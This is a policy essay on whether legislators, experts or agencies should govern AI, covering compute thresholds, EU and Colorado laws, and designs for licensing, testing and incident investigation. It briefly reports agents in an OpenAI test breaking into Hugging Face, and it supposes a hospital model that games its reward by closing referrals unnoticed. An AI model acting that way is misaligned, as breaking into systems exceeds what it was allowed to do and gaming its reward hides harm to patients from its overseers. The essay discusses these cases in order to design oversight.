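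Colorado's legislature passed two laws on AI in consecutive years after hearing from very different witnesses. In 2021, fourteen witnesses from insurance and business associations opposed or wanted radical changes to a bill on how insurers use AI to set prices. Twelve witnesses from civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics appeared. The vote split entirely along party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted in favour. The bills covered different subjects, so the academics may not have caused the change in voting, but they gave legislators technical advice from outside the industry.

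### Whether statutes can keep up

American states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 laws, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). Only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to an estimate by Dean Ball, a former White House official, cited by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Others set up task forces or provided funding. *Regulate, Promote, or Study* (Langehennig and Roney) identifies 3,124 AI bills in a larger collection and criticises earlier counts for ignoring what the bills do.

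Passing a major law takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states responded to the most important change in the technology by adding such rules before the Act became law in 2024, three years after the proposal.

Dickinson doubts that leaving the updates to an agency would solve this problem. American agencies must follow so many procedures to change rules that they often avoid changing them, and an old rule can then protect established companies from newcomers. A legislature can reduce the risk by writing rules about results rather than methods. For example, a duty to check whether low-ranked patients are dying would still make sense if the ambulance company switched to an entirely different kind of model. Some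 rules must use technical measures, however, and the best-known example is the computing power used to train a model.

### Computing power as a legal threshold

The EU and California both use training computation to decide which models need special rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. California's SB 53 sets the line at 10^26. Engineers estimate the number for a typical language model with a simple formula:

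operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The two legislatures were trying to identify roughly the same kind of model, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so at least one is probably not ideal.

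A fixed number also becomes less suitable as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations in 2025 could then be matched with about 6 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold based on training does not measure that computation.

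These are real faults, but legislators' ignorance did not cause them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had already used 10^26 operations as a threshold, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Experts, too, are uncertain about how a model's abilities and danger depend on computation.

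Both laws also allow for the number being wrong. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. It can also apply the rules tied to that threshold to a model below it, or accept a developer's argument that they should not apply to a model above it. California's yearly review will serve the same purpose. A legislature can recognise that the number will need changing without knowing the right one, but the review is useful only if the people who carry it out understand the subject.

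### Europe's postponement

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. A month before, an amendment postponed them to December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Act had divided the work much as the mildest version of the competence objection recommends. Legislators set broad requirements for accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, and left the technical details to European standards organisations, where company engineers and other specialists do much of the drafting. The standards were late, and without them a company that sold hiring software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. Several governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

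Lobbying played a part as well. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, and the American government was also putting pressure on the EU over its technology laws. The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the missing standards, which gave the lobbyists a good argument. The legislators' clearest mistake was setting a starting date without knowing how long the standards would take. That was poor planning, and more knowledge of machine learning would have helped only a little, since the specialists also missed their deadlines.

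### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions in May 2024. It required developers and deployers, from February 2026, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. Businesses, consumer groups and legislators negotiated for more than a year without agreeing on a replacement. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

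The law then became part of a national dispute. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would override state laws on AI. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the framework by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states, including Colorado's. Two years after it passed, the Colorado law had still not taken effect.

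Much of the argument in 2025 was about who should be liable when an employer uses a developer's product and it discriminates. Developers and the businesses that buy from them both wanted less of that liability, and both had lobbyists. Legislators could not have settled who should be liable just by knowing more about the technology. Ignorance may still explain some of the trouble. An employer who buys hiring software usually cannot see how it works, and legislators who understood this better might have divided the duties differently from the start.

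## Technical knowledge and the right to decide

Engineers at the ambulance company know more about ranking software than any city councillor. If that knowledge gives them the right to choose the software's target, the competence objection is a good reason to leave AI to the people who build it. Otherwise, the objection shows only that legislators need advice.

### Rule by guardians

Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and Confucius had held a similar view a century earlier. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of government guardianship, in which a small group rules because it has both the knowledge to find the public good and the will to pursue it. The usual argument for guardianship is that nobody votes on how to treat a burst appendix, and many questions of government are at least as difficult.

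In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) tested the idea of rule by experts on nuclear weapons policy, which he thought was the strongest case for it. Few subjects are as complex as nuclear strategy, and a mistake in no other subject could harm more people.

Dahl answered that such decisions need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. For example, experts can estimate how many people a nuclear strike would kill. In a war game that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, there were between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths, although the players had chosen only military targets. Whether any military aim could justify those deaths is a moral question. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners were better at answering it than other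 people, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

Dahl also doubted experts' judgement of facts outside their own fields, because people become experts by studying one thing and neglecting others. Technical advice also often rests on hunches about how the world works. When American planners decided to put several warheads on each missile, critics relied on common sense to warn that it would backfire. The Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. Dahl picked these examples to suit his argument, and although they show that experts make mistakes, they don't show that amateurs would make fewer.

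Dahl accepted the use of experts because a legislature can take back a decision it delegates, whereas people ruled by guardians can regain power only by revolution. His argument therefore allows an agency to set technical standards for AI, provided that elected politicians can overrule or abolish it.

Shaveko objects in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes abilities and virtues that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is probably true, but a talent for training neural networks is poor evidence of those abilities and virtues. Dahl pointed out that nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick guardians or to remove bad ones.

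### Being right and being the boss

Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that even if we could identify people with better moral judgement, they would have no automatic right to rule. He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

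Most people have never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another basis for political authority. He proposes that a claim to rule need not be acceptable to crazy or vicious people, but must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. Without this requirement, if one religion were true, its priests would be entitled to govern everybody else.

The quality of decisions still matters on this view. Choosing between two bills by coin flip would give no citizen more say than another, but hardly anyone would feel bound by the result. Estlund compares democracy with a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury was wrong still must not free the convict, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Similarly, a law on AI could bind a developer who correctly thinks it foolish, if the legislature had heard and answered the developer's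 objections.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. His suspicion has some merit, since Estlund leaves open exactly which views count as reasonable.

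But Caplan's answer is hard to apply to AI because the experts disagree. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell both know the subject well, and a legislature can't defer to both on how dangerous advanced AI will become. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified by the mistakes it saves other people from, so the justification fails if those people would make very similar mistakes in following the expert. A city that can't tell good ambulance software from bad may also be unable to tell a good consultant from a bad one.

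### Brennan's competence principle

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy by claiming only that incompetent people should not be bosses. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant, it would be wrong to enforce the verdict, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Brennan infers that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force because of a decision made incompetently.

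Brennan applies this principle to voters and would let only those with enough political knowledge vote, perhaps after an exam. Such a system is a form of epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge. In *Epistocracy at Aeon*, he says the aim is to keep the ignorant from drowning out a large number of informed citizens, which need not mean rule by a few technocrats.

Estlund's main reply is that the people who pass the exam may share a bias that outweighs their knowledge. Suppose a city let only residents who passed a statistics test vote on its benefit software. Those voters would understand error rates, but perhaps few of them would ever have waited six weeks for a payment. Brennan answers in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape this objection. He also admits that reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the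 line between competent and incompetent voters. He thinks this makes a restricted vote unjust, but less unjust than letting everyone vote.

If Brennan is right, a legislature that knows nothing about AI should not regulate it until it has learned more. His principle does not strictly cover AI developers, because companies don't rule by force, but the reasoning behind it also counts against them. Brennan objects to careless decisions that put people at risk without their agreement. OpenAI's staff knew a great deal about AI models when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June, but they did not know what their agents would do to another company.

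### A fraud detector with two settings

A small example makes the difference between technical and moral questions easier to see. Suppose a benefit office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its software scores each claim and flags those above a cut-off. The office can choose between two cut-offs.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 1,200 |
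| Frauds missed | 200 | 800 |
| Honest people wrongly flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of flagged people who are honest | 84% | 45% |

An engineer can supply these numbers by testing the software on claims that officers have already investigated. Setting A catches 600 more frauds and wrongly flags 8,820 more people, or about 15 honest people for each extra fraud. Engineering knowledge can't determine whether that trade-off is acceptable.

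The answer depends partly on what happens to people after the software flags them. Suppose stopping a fraud saves the office $5,000 on average. Stopping the 600 extra frauds then saves $3 million, and setting A is the better choice if wrongly flagging someone does less than about $340 of harm. The harm is probably smaller than that if an officer only makes a phone call, but it could easily be larger if the office stops the payments for six weeks, because some families will fall behind on their rent.

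An economist could estimate the cost of late rent and evictions, but could not calculate how much hardship an innocent person should bear so that taxpayers lose less to fraud. Two people who agree on every number could still choose different settings without either making a technical mistake.

Technical knowledge can also produce better options. With better data, the engineer might find a third setting that catches 1,800 frauds and wrongly flags only 980 people. Almost everyone would prefer it to both A and B, so there would be little to argue about. Experts' claim to decide is strongest when people already agree on what they want.

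### Releasing a frontier model

Releasing a frontier model raises the same problem, except that nobody has reliable numbers. Suppose a developer has a model that would speed up medical research and save 10,000 lives in its first year. The model also has a small chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. One group of experts puts this chance at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in 50.

The expected number of deaths is 100 on the first estimate and 20,000 on the second. The release therefore prevents far more deaths than it causes if the first group is right, but causes twice as many as it prevents if the second group is right. More testing might narrow the gap, but no one can check the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex questions on which sufficiently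 robust expertise doesn't exist. Somebody must then decide how cautious to be while the experts disagree.

People who agreed on the odds could still disagree about the release, either because they weigh the outcomes differently or because they refuse some risks altogether. If everyone put the chance of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000, the release would cause 1,000 expected deaths and save ten times as many lives. Some people would accept that, while others would refuse any avoidable risk of a million people dying at once. Dahl gave a similar example about nuclear war. One strategy has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost everyone in the United States. Another is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. He thought that expertise could not settle which to choose.

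People can agree on how likely AI is to go badly and still disagree about whether to build it. Elon Musk said in October 2024 that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He expects AI to turn out well, and his company xAI builds frontier models, but someone else with the same estimate could want to ban them.

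*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists, rather than democratic deliberation, are setting the level of risk that society will tolerate. It contrasts this with older work on risk, including a proposal to keep a design's risk to about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Engineers can work out whether a design meets such a target, but they can't use engineering to decide whether the target should be a hundredth or a tenth. The paper's claim is somewhat exaggerated, because California's legislature itself chose the figure of 50 deaths in SB 53. But that figure helps define which risks the law covers, and doesn't set how likely a disaster may be before a developer must hold a model back.

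### Values inside the numbers

Supplying the numbers for other people to choose between already involves values, because someone has to choose what to measure. For the benefit office's table, someone had to decide what counts as fraud. If fraud includes reporting earnings a week late, there might be 5,000 fraudulent claims instead of 2,000. The table also counts all 9,800 wrongly flagged people alike, but the errors would look much worse if 6,000 of those people were casual workers whom the software had also flagged the year before. And it leaves out people who were entitled to benefits but were too afraid of an accusation to apply.

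The same thing happens with advanced models. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, so the results it used to decide on the release showed little about that danger.

It seems more sensible to let other people help choose the measurements than to conclude that engineers will make the moral choices whatever the law says. These people would need some technical knowledge to do this well, but those affected often know things that the designers don't. In Australia, welfare recipients and their advocates identified the fault in income averaging within months. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that a method for training a model to follow certain norms does not determine who should choose the norms. If a developer trains a model on ratings of its answers, for instance, either ethicists or the affected public could decide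 what the ratings should be.

A more serious problem is that people who can't follow the evidence may misjudge the trade-off. The software in setting A judges 90% of claims correctly, yet 84% of the people it flags are honest, which many voters, and probably some ministers, wouldn't guess. LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* warns that ignoring expertise can do great harm and can threaten equal freedom, for example if a decision violates the rights of a minority.

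But expertise does not reliably protect people from misjudging risks. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first, but most chose the second when the experimenters described the same options in different words. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

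The experiment suggests that whoever words the question can influence the answer, which is a reason not to let the developer be the only one to present the evidence. In a trial, each side tries to expose what the other has left out, and twelve people without legal training then reach a verdict. Jurors make mistakes, and trials are slow. Citizens' assemblies provide some evidence on whether ordinary people can assess information about AI in a similar way.

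### Experts who work for developers

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on releasing products. Even honest employees may give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, as it often is shortly before a release.

Experts with no financial interest in their subject can still be biased and judge it poorly. The mathematician John Kemeny led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Dahl quotes his complaint that he had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on fanaticism, and who stated with certainty things they knew to be only small possibilities.

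The bias doesn't always favour the employer. Evan Hubinger works for Anthropic and says publicly that AI could well kill everyone. Ignoring people like him would be foolish, since outsiders rarely have the same information. But people with an interest in a decision can give evidence without also making the decision.

Finding a judge who is both independent and well informed may be difficult. A commentary published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, discusses Scherer's work and warns that AI companies may hire the experts a regulator would need. Experts may also move between companies and regulators, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient.

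### Deference to technologists

Some people worry that governments know too little about AI, while others think governments listen too much to people who know only about AI. Mittelsteadt (2023) warned of "excessive deference to technologists" in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. He counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI. Mittelsteadt is himself a computer scientist and was then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets.

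Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up to study whether the government should give researchers computing power and data. The worry was that computing costs kept smaller organisations out of AI. Whether they did is a question for economists, but Congress required the task force's twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report contained detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve. According to Mittelsteadt, market research suggested that computing costs were mostly not a substantial barrier.

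This is a single case, and Mittelsteadt accepts that the service may still be a good idea. He also agrees that most government bodies need more technical staff. His complaint is compatible with the evidence that legislators lack technical advice, because a government can employ too few engineers while putting too many in charge of committees. Adding economists and doctors would help a committee understand the facts, but economists have no more right than engineers to decide how many honest people a benefit office may accuse.

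In 2023, Eric Schmidt wanted the industry to set its own limits. But in December 2024, he told ABC News that government had a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions", Confino reported. He said the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had believed that the future of intelligence should not be left to people like Schmidt.

### Five tests for an institution

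If technologists should not decide alone, the next question is which institutions should share decisions with them or have authority over them. The cases so far suggest five tests for any such institution.

| Test | What it requires | A case in which it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The institution can find out how a system works and what it does to people | Dutch officials saw a high risk score but not the reasons for it |
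| Independence | The people who decide do not gain from a release or lose by refusing it | Michigan's agency gained from the penalties that its own system imposed |
| Accountability to those affected | People at risk can demand reasons and have a bad decision corrected | MiDAS took money from people's wages without a prior hearing |
| Speed | The institution can act before most of the harm has happened | Robodebt ran for more than four years |
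| Power to stop a release | The institution can keep a system out of use, or withdraw it, against its owner's wishes | Tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it |

Accountability is the hardest of these to judge from outside. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: decision-makers must provide information, someone must be able to question them about it, and they must face consequences if they have done badly. The paper rates accountability as strained if the information depends on self-reporting. OpenAI's account of the July attack would receive that rating at best, because the outside investigators' agreement excluded the extent of the break-in.

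Many of the people a frontier model puts at risk live in countries whose governments have no say over its release. Even an institution that answers fully to American voters is not accountable to those people.

The tests can also conflict. Consulting everyone affected by a model could take months, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only hours. A law could let a few officials halt a system immediately and require them to justify the halt in public within, say, a month. Knowledge and independence are harder to reconcile while most experts work for developers.

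No single institution is likely to do well on all five tests. Scherer notes that courts, for instance, usually act only after someone has been harmed. An institution that fails one test can still be useful if another institution makes up for the weakness. The Dutch National Ombudsman, for example, criticised the tax authority, but the families also needed someone who could make the authority stop.

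## Specialist public agencies

The usual reply to the competence objection is delegation, in which a legislature transfers detailed decisions to another body within limits it sets. For example, a legislature rarely decides whether a new heart drug is safe enough to sell. It passes a law with an aim, such as keeping dangerous drugs off the market, and gives an agency the staff and powers to pursue it. The agency writes rules and decides cases, courts check that it obeys the law, and the legislature can overrule or abolish it.

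Suppose a developer has built a model that runs hospital appointment desks. It reads doctors' referrals, books scans, and can write and run its own programs. In training, the developer rewarded it for keeping the waiting list short. It has learned to close any referral with a missing form, because patients with closed referrals no longer count as waiting, and nobody has noticed. A licensing agency, a testing institute and an accident investigator could each find this fault, but at different times and with different powers.

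### Permission before release

Under pre-approval, a developer may not release a system until a public body permits it. The best-known such body is the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gained this power after a disaster that Tutt recounts in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet liquid so that children would take it. The liquid was a chemical used as antifreeze, but the company never tested it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

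Tutt wants a similar agency for the most complex and dangerous algorithms. The developer would have to prove that its system is safe and effective for its intended use, and that it has taken satisfactory measures against misuse. If the evidence is unclear, the system would stay off the market, whereas under most current law it stays on the market until someone proves it does harm.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how approval of a frontier model could work, drawing mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

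1. Before training, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the agency writes a list of requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the agency issues a document that states where the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

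The agency might require that the hospital model never remove a patient from the list without a clerk's approval. The developer could test this by running the model on 50,000 old referrals and counting how many it closes without approval. If the test revealed that fault, the agency could refuse permission or attach a condition. Tutt gives the example of a self-driving program approved only for highways. Similarly, the agency could let the hospital model book scans but not close referrals, and penalise a hospital that used it for both.

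Medicines law shows how a refusal would work. The FDA writes to the company explaining what is wrong with its application. The company can do more tests and try again, or ask for a hearing and then take the agency to a federal appeals court. The judges mainly examine whether the agency followed the law and had enough evidence for its decision.

The agency will find the fault in the hospital model only if somebody thinks to write a requirement about closed referrals. Otherwise the model could pass every test, and hospitals might trust it more because it had a licence. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that approval could become "check-box certification". *Certified Safe* itself lists writing complete requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges.

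Some harms are also too rare to test for in advance. Tutt suggests that a self-driving program should have to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident is

e^(−rn)

At a rate of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the chance of having none falls to 5% after about 265 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve years to cover that distance, even with no fatal accidents. Tutt also proposes a limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles, which the same cars could show they meet in about two months if nobody was hurt. An agency would probably have to approve the program based on injuries, then watch for deaths after release.

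The timing of approval matters as much as the tests. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA delayed its approval, and doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the company had already given out tens of thousands of doses in the United States, because the law let doctors try an unapproved drug on patients if they called it an experiment. AI has a similar gap. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking a test inside OpenAI. This is a good argument for requiring permission before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, or at least before a developer runs a model with its safeguards off.

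In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simple approval rules would suit frontier models. A drug is a fixed substance, but customers give a model new tools and instructions, so it is hard to define what the agency has approved. Harm from AI can also spread to people who never used it. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

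### Approving a bad system or refusing a good one

A licensing agency can make two errors. It can approve a dangerous system, or it can refuse a useful one. Suppose there is a chance p that a system is dangerous. If it is, approving it costs H lives a year, and if it is not, approving it saves B lives a year. Approval saves more lives than it costs, on average, only if

p < B / (B + H)

Suppose good ambulance software would save 100 lives a year and bad software would cause 900 deaths a year. The agency should approve the software only if the chance that it is bad is below 10%. If the agency puts the chance at 20%, approving the software would, on average, cause 100 more deaths a year than it prevented.

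Testing the software first is also better than refusing it outright. The agency could spend three months running it on old calls whose outcomes it already knows. If the test shows whether the software is good, the agency can approve good software for the remaining nine months and save an average of 60 lives in the first year. But if the chance that the software is bad is only 2%, approving it at once saves 80 lives on average, while testing it first saves about 74. More testing is therefore worth the delay only when there is enough doubt about the software.

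Officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a useful one, which tends to make agencies too cautious. If an approved drug kills people, their families can appear at a hearing, but people who die waiting for a useful drug seldom know that it would have saved them. People with AIDS were an exception. They knew what they were waiting for, and their protests in the 1980s helped push the FDA to approve some drugs faster. Patients on a waiting list would probably not protest a delay to scheduling software they had never heard of.

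### One agency or many

R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* objects that AI has too many uses for one agency. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with those in music, and dozens of existing agencies know their own fields. An agency with power over every use would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". The article adds that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so a formal approval could be obsolete before it was granted.

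Tutt would reduce the problem by sorting algorithms according to how predictable and explainable they are, and exempting the vast majority from scrutiny. He also points out that the same program could one day drive a car and fly an aircraft. Separate agencies might then make conflicting rules for it, and an agency for which AI is a minor concern may lack both the expertise and the motivation to supervise it. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get certain updates approved in advance.

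Both sides are partly right about the hospital model. An AI agency would know that models often exploit loopholes in their rewards, while a health regulator would know what happens to a patient whose referral disappears. It seems sensible for one agency to examine general-purpose models and for others to examine their uses, roughly as the EU does. But the fault lies in how the model and the hospital interact, so the law must also specify which agency has to act when each thinks the other is responsible.

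### Testing without the power to forbid

A testing institute examines models and reports what it finds, but cannot stop a release. The developer of the hospital model might give the institute access to it a few weeks before launch. Testers would connect it to a simulated hospital system, give it difficult referrals and perhaps notice that patients were disappearing from the list. The developer could then fix the model or release it anyway. If the release harmed patients, the institute could test the next version but could not order hospitals to stop using the released one.

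The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded specialist agency. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget added £120 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year from Congress. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its share of a two-year government loan brings this year's funding to about $15 million, and AISI has more than three times as many staff.

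Both AISI and CAISI struggle to match industry pay. In 2025, AISI advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, and most American federal specialists cannot earn much more than $195,000. Frontier developers often offer two or three times as much, not counting shares. Both institutes have still attracted excellent people, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

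Developers give the institutes unusual access. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, as Edwards reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). AISI's results seem more visible. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses that it kept secret, since part of its work is classified.

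This access is voluntary, and even a willing developer may not be free to grant it. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American labs had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. AISI had regained access by 12 October, when the British AI minister said the institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. However much Britain spends on testers, their access depends on the goodwill of American companies and the American president.

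CAISI's troubles are mostly political. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration disliked. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Around the same time, it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently run tests a few days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

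The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, and outsiders can hardly check while the centre publishes nothing.

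A developer may show its worst results more readily to a tester that has no power to block a release. But a tester without power also can't require a test, so a developer with something to hide, which most needs testing, can decline.

### Finding the cause after an accident

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It can demand records and question witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, which companies and regulators may reject. Courts cannot use its accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, so engineers have less to fear from telling investigators what went wrong.

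The board's investigation of the 2018 Uber crash found that the car's emergency brake had been disabled. It also found that the car detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier path each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The board also examined the company's management and criticised its safety culture. It recommended that the federal road safety regulator require all companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety assessments, which until then had been voluntary.

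An investigator would do nothing about the hospital model before its release. Once patients had missed scans, it would collect the model's records from every hospital, find the closed referrals and trace them to the reward for keeping the list short. It could then warn other developers that use similar rewards. On their own, the hospitals might have blamed their clerks for the missing forms. A licensing agency that had approved the model would also have a motive to blame someone else. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation partly because investigators may have to criticise regulators.

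Unless the investigator also studied near misses, investigations would still start only after people had been harmed. Aviation has a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots and others report mistakes that hurt nobody. The security alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026 was a near miss. An outside investigator who had heard about the alert and the message board an OpenAI team had noticed in May would have had a good chance of warning the company before July.

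No agency yet does this job for AI with the NTSB's powers. Britain has come closest to creating one. Its October budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The government is also considering rules on reporting serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that these rules might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital could then have to report it without the developer having to share its records.

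In the United States, members of both parties in the House of Representatives have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly. That could help Congress respond, but a caucus is an informal group and cannot compel a company to hand over records.

### The European Commission's new powers

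The European Union has the strongest agency for frontier models so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can examine a model before its release. Developers still do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

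The Commission sent its first formal questions within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, and can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

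After the summer's incidents, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far it has mostly asked questions, and an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged it to use the rest of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

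The Commission is trying to reduce that dependence. It has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models. Until these are ready, it can order a developer to fix a model but will struggle to check whether the fix has worked.

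### Proposals in the United States

American federal agencies have no comparable powers over frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review scheme in June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing. Congress could still require licences, and several bills would be steps towards doing so.

| Bill | Before release | If something goes wrong | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
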